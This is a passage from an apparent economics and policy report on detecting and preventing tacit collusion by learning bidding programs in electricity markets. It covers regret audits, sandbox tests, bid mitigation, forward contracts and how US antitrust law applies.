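Proz and Huber label the hours in the Brindisi case collusive, but the Italian authority treated the companies' behaviour as individual conduct. A program trained on such labels learns to recognise withholding, which a large seller can also do alone. There are no labels for learning bidders, because no one has yet confirmed collusion by such bidders in a power market.

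Other screens are based on theory, so they need no past cases. Harrington (2024) proposes one for firms that buy pricing software from the same vendor. The adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated their decision to adopt the software, but should not depend on that number if each firm decided independently. This screen could support a claim that a vendor and its clients had an agreement, but it does not apply to programs that learn separately.

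### Reading a program's inputs

An authority with access to a bidder's software could check whether it uses rivals' past bids. A program that doesn't use them seems unable to punish rivals. Harrington suggested in 2018 that, in a market as simple as the one Calvano and colleagues studied, the law could prohibit programs that base prices on a rival's past prices.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) tested this idea by letting each program in that market see only its own last price. With five possible prices, the programs still settled closer to the monopoly price than to the Nash price. When Courthoud forced one program to undercut, its rival did not react because it could not see the change. The program that had undercut then punished itself by lowering its price further and losing profit for a few rounds before returning to the high price.

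A program keeps this self-defeating habit because it rarely experiments twice in a row late in training. It tries a lower price once and earns more. In the next round it follows its usual rule after a low price, which is to go lower still, and the poor result counts against the first price cut. If it had kept the first lower price instead, it would have found a lasting gain.

Courthoud notes that the behaviour meets Harrington's definition of collusion because it rewards the high price and punishes leaving it. Under the table above, it counts as failed learning, because no rival would take away the gain from leaving the high price. In either case, buyers pay a high price, and an inspection of the programs' inputs would find nothing wrong.

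Restricting inputs could even make collusion worse. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found that programs that could observe only their own past prices learned simpler rules, which in some settings kept prices high even against partners they had not trained with. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* reports that when sellers change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what their programs observe. But a rival's bid is hard to hide in a power auction, because a generator that offered its capacity at €100 and sold nothing can infer that someone undercut it.

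### Testing programs in a sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an authority can run the firms' programs without affecting the market. The authority could force one program to undercut and watch the others, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did in the first of their three tests. This addresses the third question directly.

The authority would have to test together the programs that bid against each other in the market. Eschenbaum and colleagues found, as Calvano and colleagues had, that collusion broke down when trained programs met new opponents. An authority that tested one firm's program against a standard opponent could therefore see competitive bids even if the program colludes with its real rival every day.

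A single forced price cut also reveals only one path. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose freezing both programs and asking what each would do in every possible situation. In the two-bid version of the generators' market, where each bids €100 or €70 and remembers the last auction, there are four situations. This map compares two programs that use win-stay, lose-shift with two that always compete:

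| Last bids | Next bids (win-stay, lose-shift) | Next bids (always compete) |
|---|---|---|
| €100 and €100 | €100 and €100 | €70 and €70 |
| €100 and €70 | €70 and €70 | €70 and €70 |
| €70 and €100 | €70 and €70 | €70 and €70 |
| €70 and €70 | €100 and €100 | €70 and €70 |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, bidders always pass through the pair of low bids before returning to the high price after a deviation. Competitive programs go directly to their resting point from any situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this difference by counting how many situations lead back through the most common intermediate situation, and how many lead directly to the resting point. An auditor can make both counts without knowing costs, demand or even which bids are high.

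They trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market of Calvano and colleagues, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of bottlenecks and −0.67 with the number of direct routes. Among the most collusive pairs, those with a discount factor of 0.95 and a profit gain above 0.8, a typical bottleneck lay on the way back from 223 of 224 situations.

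These correlations are too weak to decide a case, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cut-off above which a pair counts as collusive. A bottleneck could come from a plant's technical limits or from a situation the programs rarely encountered in training. The method also misses sellers that punish a deviation by competing forever, because there is no route back to collusion for it to find. The number of questions also grows very fast. The market of Calvano and colleagues has only 225 situations, but four generators with 15 possible bids each and a memory of two rounds can face about 2.6 billion. Real programs may also randomise their bids or keep learning after the authority has taken its copy.

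Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that sandboxes are reliable. The inputs a program meets in the market may differ from any the regulator thinks of, and a firm could hide the bad behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. They are also doubtful about reading source code, because it is expensive, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network.

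### Retraining one program

Courthoud proposes restarting one program's exploration while keeping its rival's rule frozen. If the retrained program finds a much more profitable strategy, the old prices were not competitive. In Courthoud's simulations, retraining raised profits both for programs that observed their rival's prices and for those that did not. Retraining changed nothing when the rival always charged the Nash price.

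The test separates market power from the last two explanations in the table but cannot separate those two from each other. If a generator's rival bids €100 whatever happens, the retrained generator will soon learn to profit by undercutting it, although nobody was colluding. If the rival follows win-stay, lose-shift and the discount factor is above two thirds, the generator gains nothing from retraining, because staying at €100 is already the best reply. The test would therefore miss the most stable form of collusion. This matters in practice because about half of the pairs trained by Calvano and colleagues were exact best replies to each other.

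Retraining in a live market would also be expensive, and every competitor would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's records. A learning program occasionally bids at random, which creates small natural experiments. The auditor takes the most recent result for each situation and price, calculates the best strategy those results imply, and compares it with the program's own. In the simulations, the calculated strategy was consistently more competitive than the program's own when the programs had been colluding, and the same when the rival had priced at the Nash level. But where programs saw each other's prices, the calculated strategy did not earn significantly more when tested, which suggests that it partly reflected noise.

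### Auditing regret

Hartline and colleagues would judge a seller by its results, without opening its software. They call a seller non-collusive if it comes close to making its best reply to the market it faces, whatever its rivals do. Instead of ordinary regret, which considers only one fixed bid, they use the stricter swap regret, which they call calibrated regret:

$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u(\sigma(b_t), r_t) - u(b_t, r_t) \right]$$

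As before, *u* is the profit in one auction, *b*ₜ and *r*ₜ are the bidder's and its rival's bids, and *T* is the number of auctions. σ (sigma) is a rule that replaces each bid with another, for example changing every €100 bid to €70.

The two generators show why the difference matters. Let demand be 50 MW and the possible bids €40, €70 and €100. In half of the auctions both bid €100, and in the other half both bid €40. Each earns €2,000 in the first kind of auction and €500 in the second, or €1,250 on average. These are the alternatives for one of them:

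| Alternative | Profit when rival bids €100 | Profit when rival bids €40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | €2,000 | €500 | €1,250 |
| Always €40 | €1,000 | €500 | €750 |
| Always €70 | €2,500 | €0 | €1,250 |
| Always €100 | €2,000 | €0 | €1,000 |
| €70 in place of €100, €40 unchanged | €2,500 | €500 | €1,500 |

No fixed bid does better than the actual ones, so ordinary regret is zero. Calibrated regret, the stricter measure, is €250 per auction. It detects the generator because the bids show that the generator could tell the two kinds of auction apart. Two firms can both bid high on windless evenings and still pass, provided each bid was close to the best reply on such evenings.

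The audit has four steps:

1. The firm logs each bid, the quantity it sold and the probabilities with which its program chose among the possible bids.
2. The auditor estimates what other bids would have sold, using the auctions in which the program happened to make them. If the program bids €70 only 5% of the time, each of those auctions counts twenty times.
3. The auditor calculates regret for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest figure, which gives the firm the benefit of the doubt.
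4. The auditor adds a margin of error and compares the total with a threshold.

The original audit works only if the program occasionally tries each possible bid, including, for a generator, bids far below its cost. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and assumes the worst about bids the program never tries, which puts the burden of proof on the firm. If the program has bid €40 and €100 but never €70, the auditor assumes that €70 would have sold as much as €40.

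Both versions need a great deal of data. The number of auctions that guarantees a reliable verdict is

$$T = 2 \ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right) \left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2 \left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}} + 1\right)^2$$

where *k* is the number of possible bids, *p̄* the highest of them, *r* the regret allowed per unit of demand, α the accepted chance of error, and π the smallest probability with which the program makes any bid it uses. A firm with regret up to *r* should pass, and one with at least 2*r* should fail.

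In the example, regret of €250 on 50 MWh is €5 per MWh, so *r* has to be €2.50 for the generator to be sure of failing. With three possible bids, a 5% chance of error and a program that makes each bid at least 5% of the time, the formula gives 75 million auctions, which would take more than 700 years at one every five minutes. Even a program that chose among the three bids with equal probability would need 26 years. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer auctions may be enough in practice, but the 2025 simulations ran for a million rounds, or nine and a half years of five-minute auctions.

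The audit needs a lot of data because the auditor does not know what rivals did and must infer lost sales from rare experiments. In a power market, an operator that holds every bid can avoid this problem by calculating those sales directly.

Uncertainty about costs is harder to remove. If the generator's cost were €40, bidding €70 instead of €100 would gain it nothing, because it would sell twice as much at half the margin. So a firm with a true cost of €20 passes the audit if the auditor accepts €40 as plausible. Hartline and colleagues found the same effect with Q-learning sellers that had settled above the competitive price. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. Fuel prices narrow the range of plausible costs for a gas plant, but the cost for a battery or a reservoir depends on price forecasts, about which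 the owner and the auditor may reasonably disagree.

A firm can also fail the audit without colluding, because a program that optimises badly has high regret too. Hartline and colleagues accept this because, they argue, good algorithms are easy to obtain and no firm has a business reason to use a bad one. That makes sense for a rule about which programs firms may use, but a failed audit is not enough to show that two firms colluded.

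### When low regret goes with high prices

Whether passing the audit guarantees low prices depends on the kind of regret and on who passes. In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) study sellers of an identical product, where the cheapest seller takes the whole market. They prove that, for any demand curve, two sellers can both have low ordinary regret and still keep prices high. In their calculations, each could earn up to about 37% of a monopolist's profit. For the two generators at 50 MW, that would be about €1,470 each per auction, compared with zero profit under competition.

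Prices fall to cost if both sellers have low swap regret, but they may not if only one does. Maiti and colleagues construct a case in which prices are high even though one seller has low swap regret and the other has low ordinary regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues had already shown that prices can rise without threats when one seller has low swap regret and the other draws its prices at random. Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller in that case would fail their audit. This is correct, but it means that an authority must audit both sellers. Maiti and colleagues also prove that when there are three or more sellers, two with low swap regret are enough to bring prices down.

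The larger gap for electricity is that none of these sellers has a capacity limit. At 100 MW of demand under a uniform price, the price is already at the cap in the one-shot equilibrium, so both generators would have zero regret of either kind. The audit would correctly clear them of collusion but would not lower the price.

### Re-running the auction

The operator's records allow a more direct approach, which is to re-run a past auction with altered bids, as Eschenbaum did for Australian batteries. Two such re-runs distinguish the cases that a regret audit and a price screen each leave unclear:

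| Bids used | 50 MW, both bid €100 | 100 MW, bids of €20 and €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | Price €100 | Price €100 |
| Every generator bids cost | Price €20 | Price €20 |
| One generator changes its bid | Profit rises from €2,000 to €3,950 at a bid of €99 | No other bid earns either generator more |

The second row rules out scarcity in both columns. The third row suggests market power at 100 MW and collusion or failed learning at 50 MW. Unlike a regret audit of one firm's log, this method needs no random experiments and can be informative after a single auction.

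Detection still depends on costs, which can change from hour to hour. Hartline and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Chassang and colleagues that partly deals with this problem for procurement auctions, where the rules are known and the data include every bid. The method tests whether a firm would have gained by raising or lowering all its bids by the same percentage, while allowing its cost to differ between auctions. In electricity, forward contracts also cause a problem, because an authority that cannot see them may misjudge which bid was best for the firm.

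A re-run also holds rivals' bids fixed, so it cannot show whether they would have punished a lower bid. To find that out, the authority has to look at how rivals bid after an actual disruption. Learning programs sometimes undercut by accident while exploring, and new plants or software changes may also disturb a settled pattern. If rivals' bids repeatedly fall after such events and then recover, and demand, fuel prices and outages do not explain it, the records provide evidence close to that from a forced deviation. An authority could use re-runs to find the suspicious hours and reserve sandbox tests for the few firms involved.

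### Current monitoring

In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced that it is "actively screening for algorithmic collusion". According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), it uses machine learning and AI agents alongside traditional tools, and has developed the expertise to investigate firms' algorithms. It treats the results from these tools as one part of the evidence, not a substitute for legal and economic analysis. The statement does not explain how the screens work or mention electricity, so it is hard to tell whether they could distinguish collusion from a pivotal supplier's market power.

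The CMA also relies on people coming forward. It pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. A tip exposed the Campania cartel, which price data had not revealed. Tips are less likely to expose collusion by independent learners, because there may be no one at either firm who knows about it.

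Energy Consumers Australia granted the University of New South Wales 185,000 Australian dollars for the *Open market monitoring project*, which was still under way in July 2026. The researchers are developing ways to study bidding strategies in the electricity market and detect patterns that could move prices, including tacit or algorithmic collusion. They are also building open-source online tools for monitoring the market. Australia publishes the bids such tools need for screens and re-runs, but outsiders can't tell from the bids alone whether two batteries that hold back power at the same time run separate programs or the same one.

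## Auction and market rules that could prevent it

An operator can try to prevent collusion by changing the rules so that high prices earn sellers less, are harder to sustain or are harder for a program to learn. Detection may fail, and it comes only after buyers have paid the high price. A staff paper from the AEMC, which writes the rules for Australia's main electricity market, covers many of these options. It was written in July 2024, but the commission released it only in September 2025, as McArdle (2025) noted on the industry site WattClarity.

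### Why the AEMC's staff are worried

The staff think the risk has grown because software makes collusion easier to sustain and because sellers can see more of what their rivals do. They point to the frequent auctions and concentrated ownership described earlier, and to the data that the market operator publishes. The operator updates its forecast every five minutes and reports every network limit. Using commercial software to interpret these data, a generator can almost see how much its rivals are due to produce for the rest of the day, and how that changes after each of its own rebids. For a fee, the operator also provides an offline copy of the program that clears the market, which firms could use to test strategies.

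The staff's illustration of collusion, in which each generator withholds a tenth of its cheaper capacity, shows the price rising but does not estimate by how much. An example shows why the staff call this strategy low-risk. Suppose ten generators have 100 MW each at a cost of €20, demand is 950 MW, and other plants can supply any shortfall at €150. If each of the ten withholds 10 MW, the price rises from €20 to €150 and each earns 90 × €130 = €11,700. A generator that sells its last 10 MW instead of withholding it gains only €1,300, and the price stays at €150 unless at least five do so.

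One generator could also raise the price to €150 alone by withholding just over 50 MW, but it would earn less than €6,500 while the other nine earned €13,000 each. Ten equal sellers that each withhold a tenth of their capacity remove as much as one seller that withdraws completely. Joint withholding therefore raises the price in the same hours that each seller is pivotal. Coordination mainly spreads the lost sales across sellers, which makes withholding more attractive and harder to notice.

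The staff describe the policy problem as a "trilemma": waiting for collusion to happen is unacceptable, detecting it may be too expensive, and banning bidding software would lose its benefits. They prefer to publish only the information that sellers need to bid efficiently, make it easier for new firms to enter, and help consumers respond to prices. They also propose a working group with the AER and the national competition regulator. Renew Economy reported that the government-commissioned Nelson Review made a similar recommendation. According to WattClarity, energy ministers agreed in principle to the review's core recommendations in December 2025.

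### Publishing less, or later

The AEMC's staff suggest, as examples, that the operator could delay the release of past bids and prices, or publish only those network limits that are currently affecting the market. A delay postpones punishment. Suppose the two generators at 50 MW learn about an undercut only when the operator publishes the bids *k* rounds later. The undercutter earns almost €4,000 instead of €2,000 in each of those rounds, so collusion holds only if

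$$\delta^{k} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou gave their programs a discount factor of 0.99. With an auction every five minutes, delaying publication by 69 rounds, or just under six hours, would make undercutting profitable for them. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year could still sustain collusion with a delay of seven years. Delayed publication therefore works mainly against programs that heavily discount future profits.

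The formula also assumes that sellers can detect an undercut only from published bids, but in a market of two, a seller can easily detect one from its own lost sales. Published bids matter more with ten sellers, because each loses only a few sales to an undercutter and could attribute the loss to the weather.

The field evidence comes from markets where people, rather than programs, set prices. In Alberta, publishing offers within minutes appears to have raised prices by about 4%, although the analysts attributed the increase to market power. The AEMC's staff also cite Byrne and de Roos (2019), who studied petrol stations in Perth, where the next day's prices were public. Tacit collusion there raised margins by up to 57%. BP led the price increases, and the detailed price information made coordination easier.

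Simulations suggest that keeping winning bids secret could encourage collusion. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulated auctions, bidders without memory moved close to competitive bids once they could see the winning bid. An operator might keep this benefit by privately telling each generator what it would have earned with other bids, although this would reveal something about rivals' bids.

Secrecy also makes the market less efficient. Staff warned in their paper against publishing data that reveal a competitor's ability to store electricity. A year later, Australia's operator began publishing how full the batteries were. This seems to have improved the batteries' bids, but also to have made bids from batteries with the same software more similar relative to other pairs. Eschenbaum found that this relative increase was about three to five times as large in the markets for frequency services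 as in the energy market. Ending publication would probably make batteries waste more of their stored energy, and the evidence that publication enabled collusion is weak.

### Limits on rebidding

An operator can also slow retaliation by stopping sellers from changing their bids. The same formula applies, with *k* now the number of rounds before a rival can respond. If Australian generators had to fix their bids for a whole day, *k* would be 288 and collusion would need a discount factor of about 0.998 per round. The current rules already restrict changes in part, since sellers can change only quantities during the day and must give a specific and verifiable reason each time.

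Stricter limits on rebidding would hurt batteries most. Automated bidding now accounts for the vast majority of rebids by batteries and renewable plants, according to the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026). Fluence, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, says batteries rebid so often because they hold only a few hours of energy, so a changed forecast of wind or demand alters their plan for the rest of the day. It adds that most of their rebids also update how much power they can supply in later intervals, which the rules require them to report. The market operator could in principle freeze commercial changes and allow physical ones, but the two are hard to separate because a battery's availability at 7 p.m. depends on how much its owner chose to sell at 6 p.m.

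McArdle has suggested a fee of A$10 per rebid. A battery that rebid every five minutes would pay about A$1 million a year, or 7% of what an average 100 MW battery earned in 2024. The fee would discourage trivial rebids, but A$10 is too little to stop a large generator from rebidding to punish a rival.

No study in this literature tests a rebidding limit on learning bidders. In a 2018 review, the AEMC found that rebidding made the market more efficient but could be a problem where generators faced little competition. The AER planned to cover batteries and automated bidding in a revised guideline but has postponed the revision because a related reform was delayed. The consumer group JEC (2026) wants the regulator to keep monitoring the risk of implicit collusion and to impose special duties on AI bidding only if it can enforce them.

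### Price caps

A price cap limits how much buyers can lose. If the operator lowered the cap in the two-generator market from €100 to €60, the cartel's joint profit at 50 MW would fall from €4,000 to €2,000. The AEMC's staff add that lower returns make collusion harder to sustain, but that does not hold in this example, because the discount factor needed to sustain collusion is one half at any price.

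A cap can even help sellers coordinate by giving them an obvious price to settle on (a focal point). The staff cite Knittel and Stango (2003), who found that US credit card companies tended to move their prices towards legal ceilings above the competitive price. This matters less for electricity, because buyers barely respond to the price, so a cartel would choose the cap anyway. Europe's rule that raises the cap after repeated high prices is a greater concern, because it would let successful colluders charge more.

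A lower cap also helps when programs fail to learn, because it narrows the range of bids they explore. The program in the earlier example, which stopped learning while its rival still bid at random, would bid €40 under a cap of €60, instead of €60 under a cap of €100. Such effects could be large, judging by the British grid simulation, where the generators' average bid stayed near the middle of the permitted range.

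Some plants run for only a few hours a year and need very high prices in those hours to stay in business. A low cap could force them to close, and the remaining generators would then be pivotal more often.

### Replacing high bids with cost-based ones

Several US operators apply what amounts to a separate cap for each plant, but only when the plant faces too little competition. Economists call this bid mitigation. In *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method* (Yu, Liu and Price, 2010), researchers tested a version proposed for California, modelled on the rules of PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States. It works in four steps:

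1. The operator clears the market with only those power-line limits that it considers competitive, meaning that enough sellers can serve the customers behind them.
2. It clears the market again with all limits in force.
3. If a plant has to produce more in the second run, it is relieving a bottleneck and may have local market power. The operator cuts any bid from that plant that exceeds its estimated cost plus 10% down to that level.
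4. It clears the market a final time with the corrected bids.

The researchers simulated California's market on a 225-node grid, using demand data from May to October 2004. Twenty-three Q-learning generators chose markups of up to 16%. Before bidding, each one knew the forecast demand in its zone and the price on the most recent day with similar demand. The table shows averages over 15 runs, as increases over a market in which every generator bids its cost:

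| | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments by buyers | 9.7% | 2% |
| Total cost of generation | about 1.5% | about 0.5% |

Mitigation eliminated the largest generator's gain from strategic bidding, which had raised its profit 47.9% above what it earned under cost bidding. Mitigation also lowered generation costs, because high bids had kept some cheap plants idle while more expensive ones ran.

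The rule seems to have changed what the programs learned as well as correcting their bids. On one high-demand day, two large generators in the same area favoured markups of 12% and 8% without mitigation, and 8% and 4% with it. The second generator's markup fell even though it was already below the 10% limit. But these figures come from a single run.

Yu and colleagues describe the two generators' behaviour as implicit collusion, but the study did not calculate the one-shot equilibrium. The pair owned 64% of the area's capacity, so ordinary market power could explain their markups. The distinction hardly matters to buyers, because the rule lowers the price in either case.

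The rule misses collusion where no power line is full. If the two generators at 50 MW both bid €100 on an uncongested grid, the two runs give the same result and the operator corrects nothing. Extending mitigation to all bids would bring the price down to €22, but every plant's income would then depend on the operator's estimate of its costs. The operator can estimate a gas plant's costs from fuel prices, but a battery's cost of selling now is the profit it could have made by selling later. If the operator sets this cost too low, the battery will sell too early and be empty when the grid needs it most.

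### Forward contracts

The two generators show how far forward contracts can weaken the incentive to collude. Suppose each has a long-term contract that fixes its price for part of the 25 MW it sells at 50 MW of demand. Undercutting still gains it €2,000, but a price war now costs it less because its contract income is safe. If *f* is the contracted amount in MW, collusion holds only if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(2000 - 80f) \;\ge\; 2000.$$

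To sustain collusion, the generators need a discount factor of at least 0.50 with no contract, 0.67 with 12.5 MW under contract, and 0.83 with 20 MW under contract. If the contracts cover all 25 MW, the generators cannot sustain collusion.

This calculation assumes that the contracts never come up for renewal. The AEMC's staff warn that if high spot prices make new contracts more expensive, buyers might sign fewer of them, leaving sellers more exposed to the spot price and more eager to raise it.

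Liski and Montero (2006) show that forward trading can help firms collude, because a seller cannot win customers who have already bought from its rival. Suppose each generator sells 12.5 MW one round ahead at €100, and this demand no longer passes through the auction. A generator that undercuts its rival can then take only 12.5 MW from it and gains €1,000 instead of €2,000, while a price war still costs it €2,000 a round once the contracts expire. The discount factor required for collusion falls from one half to one third.

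Which argument applies depends on the type of contract. In Australia, contracts are mostly financial, so all the electricity still passes through the auction and a bidder who undercuts the others can win all of it. Multi-year contracts should therefore discourage collusion there, while contracts that sellers soon renew at the going price should have little effect. There is hardly any evidence on how contracts affect learning bidders. Yu and colleagues cite an equilibrium study of Texas in which large volumes of forward contracts weakened the incentive to raise prices, but they left contracts out of their own simulation.

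One simulation tested an arrangement in which retailers own power plants. A retailer that buys more electricity than it generates loses money when the price rises. Five retailers each had a peak demand of twice their own plant's capacity, and their bidding programs learned to bid close to cost. Independent generators with the same plants learned much higher markups. Total payments by buyers fell both with and without mitigation. However, retailers with their own plants need less from the contract market, which could make it harder for smaller rivals to buy there.

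### Responsive demand, new lines and more owners

If customers use less when the price rises, a cartel earns less. The AEMC's staff are promoting smart meters and flexible devices such as batteries and pool pumps partly for this reason. Customers would have to cut their use a lot to change the price a cartel chooses. Suppose demand is 50 MW at €20 and falls in a straight line as the price rises. A cartel would still charge €100 unless demand at that price fell below 25 MW. If demand fell only to 40 MW, the cartel's profit would drop from €4,000 to €3,200, but the price would be the same.

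Home batteries could respond more to rising prices than households themselves do. Renew Economy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* presents them as a possible answer to collusion, since they could supply power whenever the price rose. But if one company's program runs thousands of them, they behave like one large seller. Abada and Lambin found that battery programs became more competitive when each small battery learned separately.

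New power lines let distant plants compete with local ones. In the simulations of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, markups were much lower when the lines had no limits. That is the most new lines could achieve, since no real grid has unlimited capacity. The researchers did not test partial upgrades, and they tested for collusion only in markets with line limits. New lines would mainly reduce market power, and they are expensive and take years to build. Batteries placed behind a bottleneck can provide some of the same competition sooner.

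New owners make it harder to sustain a high price, at least in the market Calvano and colleagues studied, where the profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 56% with four. Fluence estimated in 2025 that firms new to bidding large plants would control about 40% of Australia's 10.5 GW of financed large batteries by the end of 2027. According to Enerdata (2026), the AER found that growth in batteries, wind and solar eased pressure on the wholesale market in 2025. Vorrath (2026) also reports that prices are falling because battery capacity has nearly tripled and ownership of wind and solar farms has become more diverse.

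These reports concern competition in general, not collusion between programs. Batteries can also set high prices, and established power companies own or control many of them. In the second quarter of 2025, the average price when batteries set it was A$478 per MWh, almost three times the average when gas plants set it. Batteries sell mostly in expensive hours, so this difference alone does not show that they were withholding supply.

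### Limiting a software provider's share

More owners help less if they all use the same software. Eschenbaum found that batteries appeared to protect the profits of rivals with the same software only when the software's provider ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity near the margin. A regulator could limit each provider's share accordingly. Fluence and Tesla each run more than half of the battery capacity with a known provider in at least one region, so both would have to give up clients there. But in South Australia, seven providers serve nine batteries, and the largest has 29%.

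Eschenbaum also gives a reason to limit providers' shares that does not depend on collusion. In a simple model, each program raises its bids when it expects electricity to be scarce. If most batteries rely on one provider's forecast, their bids rise and fall together. The average price stays the same, but prices rise in scarce hours, when consumers use more electricity. In the Australian data, batteries with the same software bid more alike in regions where fewer providers dominated. The comparison covers only four regions, so other differences between them could explain this.

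A limit would be hard to apply. The 30% threshold refers to capacity near the margin, which changes every five minutes, but a practical rule would have to use installed capacity. The threshold also comes from one study of 19 batteries. Some owners would have to give up the software they consider best, and new providers might struggle if they could not grow.

The AER has chosen a milder approach. In a non-binding bulletin, it says it expects bids made through an outside provider to be independent and to reflect each owner's equipment, other assets and commercial aims. It considers automated bids riskier when the owner cannot check or adjust them. Fluence says its clients already choose their own price bands and limits and can enter bids by hand. Independent settings would prevent a provider from deliberately maximising its clients' joint profit, but would not stop copies of the same forecast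 from pushing bids in the same direction.

### Pay-as-bid or a uniform price

The AEMC's staff, citing Goldstein (1962) on auctions of government debt, think that Australia's uniform price already reduces the risk of collusion, because sellers who are paid what they bid have more reason to find out what their rivals will bid. Repeated-game theory suggests the opposite, because sellers who receive a uniform price can deter undercutting by offering part of their capacity cheaply.

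The simulations with generators mildly favour pay-as-bid. Guerci and colleagues found that it reduced collusion at low demand but made no difference at high demand, and Esmaeili Aliabadi found that it did better when the operator also broke ties at random. But both studies used small markets and simple learners, and the Campania cartel formed in a pay-as-bid balancing market.

Under pay-as-bid pricing, a cheap plant that guessed the cut-off price too high would stand idle while a more expensive one ran, and small firms would depend even more on forecasting software. The evidence is too weak to justify changing a market's pricing rule because of learning bidders alone. An operator could first try random tie-breaking, which is a smaller change.

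### Which rules have the best support

The table ranks the rules by how strong the evidence is that they would lower prices among learning bidders. The order is a judgement, and the strength of the evidence differs little among the rules in the lower half.

| Rule | Main evidence | Does it also reduce ordinary market power? |
|---|---|---|
| Bid mitigation | Simulation with learning generators on a realistic grid | Yes, its main purpose |
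| New power lines | Simulation with and without line limits | Yes |
| More independent owners and programs | Simulations of pricing programs and batteries | Yes |
| Less or later bid data | Field data on human traders, but simulations disagree | Sometimes |
| Pay-as-bid | Theory and small simulations | At high demand, in theory |
| Limits on a provider's share | One field study of batteries | Only if the provider coordinates its clients' bids |
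| Long forward contracts | Theory, with arguments on both sides | Yes |
| Responsive demand | Theory | Yes |
| Lower price caps | Theory and one study of credit cards | Limits the harm |
| Limits on rebidding | Theory | Sometimes |

The top three rules also address market power, so an operator can adopt them without first establishing why prices are high. Bid mitigation is the quickest to introduce, but it doesn't cover times when no transmission line is full. Collusion would raise prices most at those times, because competition would otherwise keep them low. Protecting buyers then would take more independent sellers, or wider mitigation in markets where the operator can estimate costs reliably. Publishing less data is a riskier general remedy, because it could help or harm buyers depending on which bidding programs the sellers use, which operators rarely know.

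## Whether competition and energy law reach it

Cartel law punishes firms for agreeing on prices or knowingly cooperating, and independent learners do neither. Separately trained programs that kept power prices high would therefore probably not break it in the United States, the European Union, Britain or Australia. Other laws do not require an agreement, including rules on dominant firms, energy-market rules, and powers to fix a market without finding that anyone broke the law. These come closer to covering such programs, but most target a single powerful seller or some form of deceit.

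### Three generators and no agreement

Suppose three generating companies each have 60 MW of capacity and a cost of €20 per MWh, and demand is 50 MW in every hour. Any one of them could meet demand alone, so the one-shot equilibrium price is €20. Each company has trained its own program on its own results and public data, and set it to maximise long-run profit. No employee has contacted a rival, and every bid is a genuine offer that the plant can honour. The programs settle at the price cap of €100 and punish undercutting. Buyers overpay by €4,000 an hour, or about €35 million a year.

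This is collusion in the economic sense. The legal case against the programs' owners would be even weaker if the programs had just failed to learn that lower bids would be more profitable.

The requirement of an agreement is deliberate. The American legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a seller who considers how its rivals will react is behaving rationally, and that a court could not forbid this without telling the seller to ignore those reactions or setting its price. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms choose to collude tacitly and that penalties could deter them. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

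Both were thinking of human managers. A court can't order a manager to forget how a rival will respond, but it could order a company to retrain its program without rivals' past bids, or with a lower discount factor. That makes Turner's objection less persuasive for software. Such an order might not work, though, since Courthoud's programs kept prices high even without access to their rivals' prices.

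### United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging parallel conduct alone is not enough for a lawsuit to proceed. The plaintiff must also allege facts that suggest an agreement, such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting independently.

Buyers in the hypothetical could point out that each generator earns about €1,330 an hour when it could earn almost €4,000 by undercutting. The generators could reply, with good reason, that undercutting would start a price war, so bidding €100 is in each one's long-run interest with or without an agreement. Posner, by then a judge, accepted in a 2015 case about text-message prices that tacit collusion is lawful, and ruled for the phone companies.

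Section 2 of the Act, which covers monopolisation, also fits badly because none of the three has a monopoly and they have not conspired to get one.

American cases about pricing software have therefore concerned links between firms. Chan (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law*, describes the prosecution of David Topkins in a case involving sellers on Amazon's marketplace. The sellers had already agreed to collude, and their software only carried out that agreement. It found the lowest price charged by any outsider and set all the sellers' prices slightly below it. Topkins received three years' probation and a fine of $20,100.

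In its case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, the Justice Department alleged in 2024 that competing landlords gave the company confidential data, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may not use rivals' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and may train on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. The three generators' separate programs use no confidential data from rivals, but the generators would face a similar case if they rented an autobidder whose vendor pooled data on their planned outages or fuel contracts.

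Using the same vendor is not enough by itself to establish an antitrust violation. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs no longer argued on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the court held that the licences themselves did not restrain competition between the hotels.

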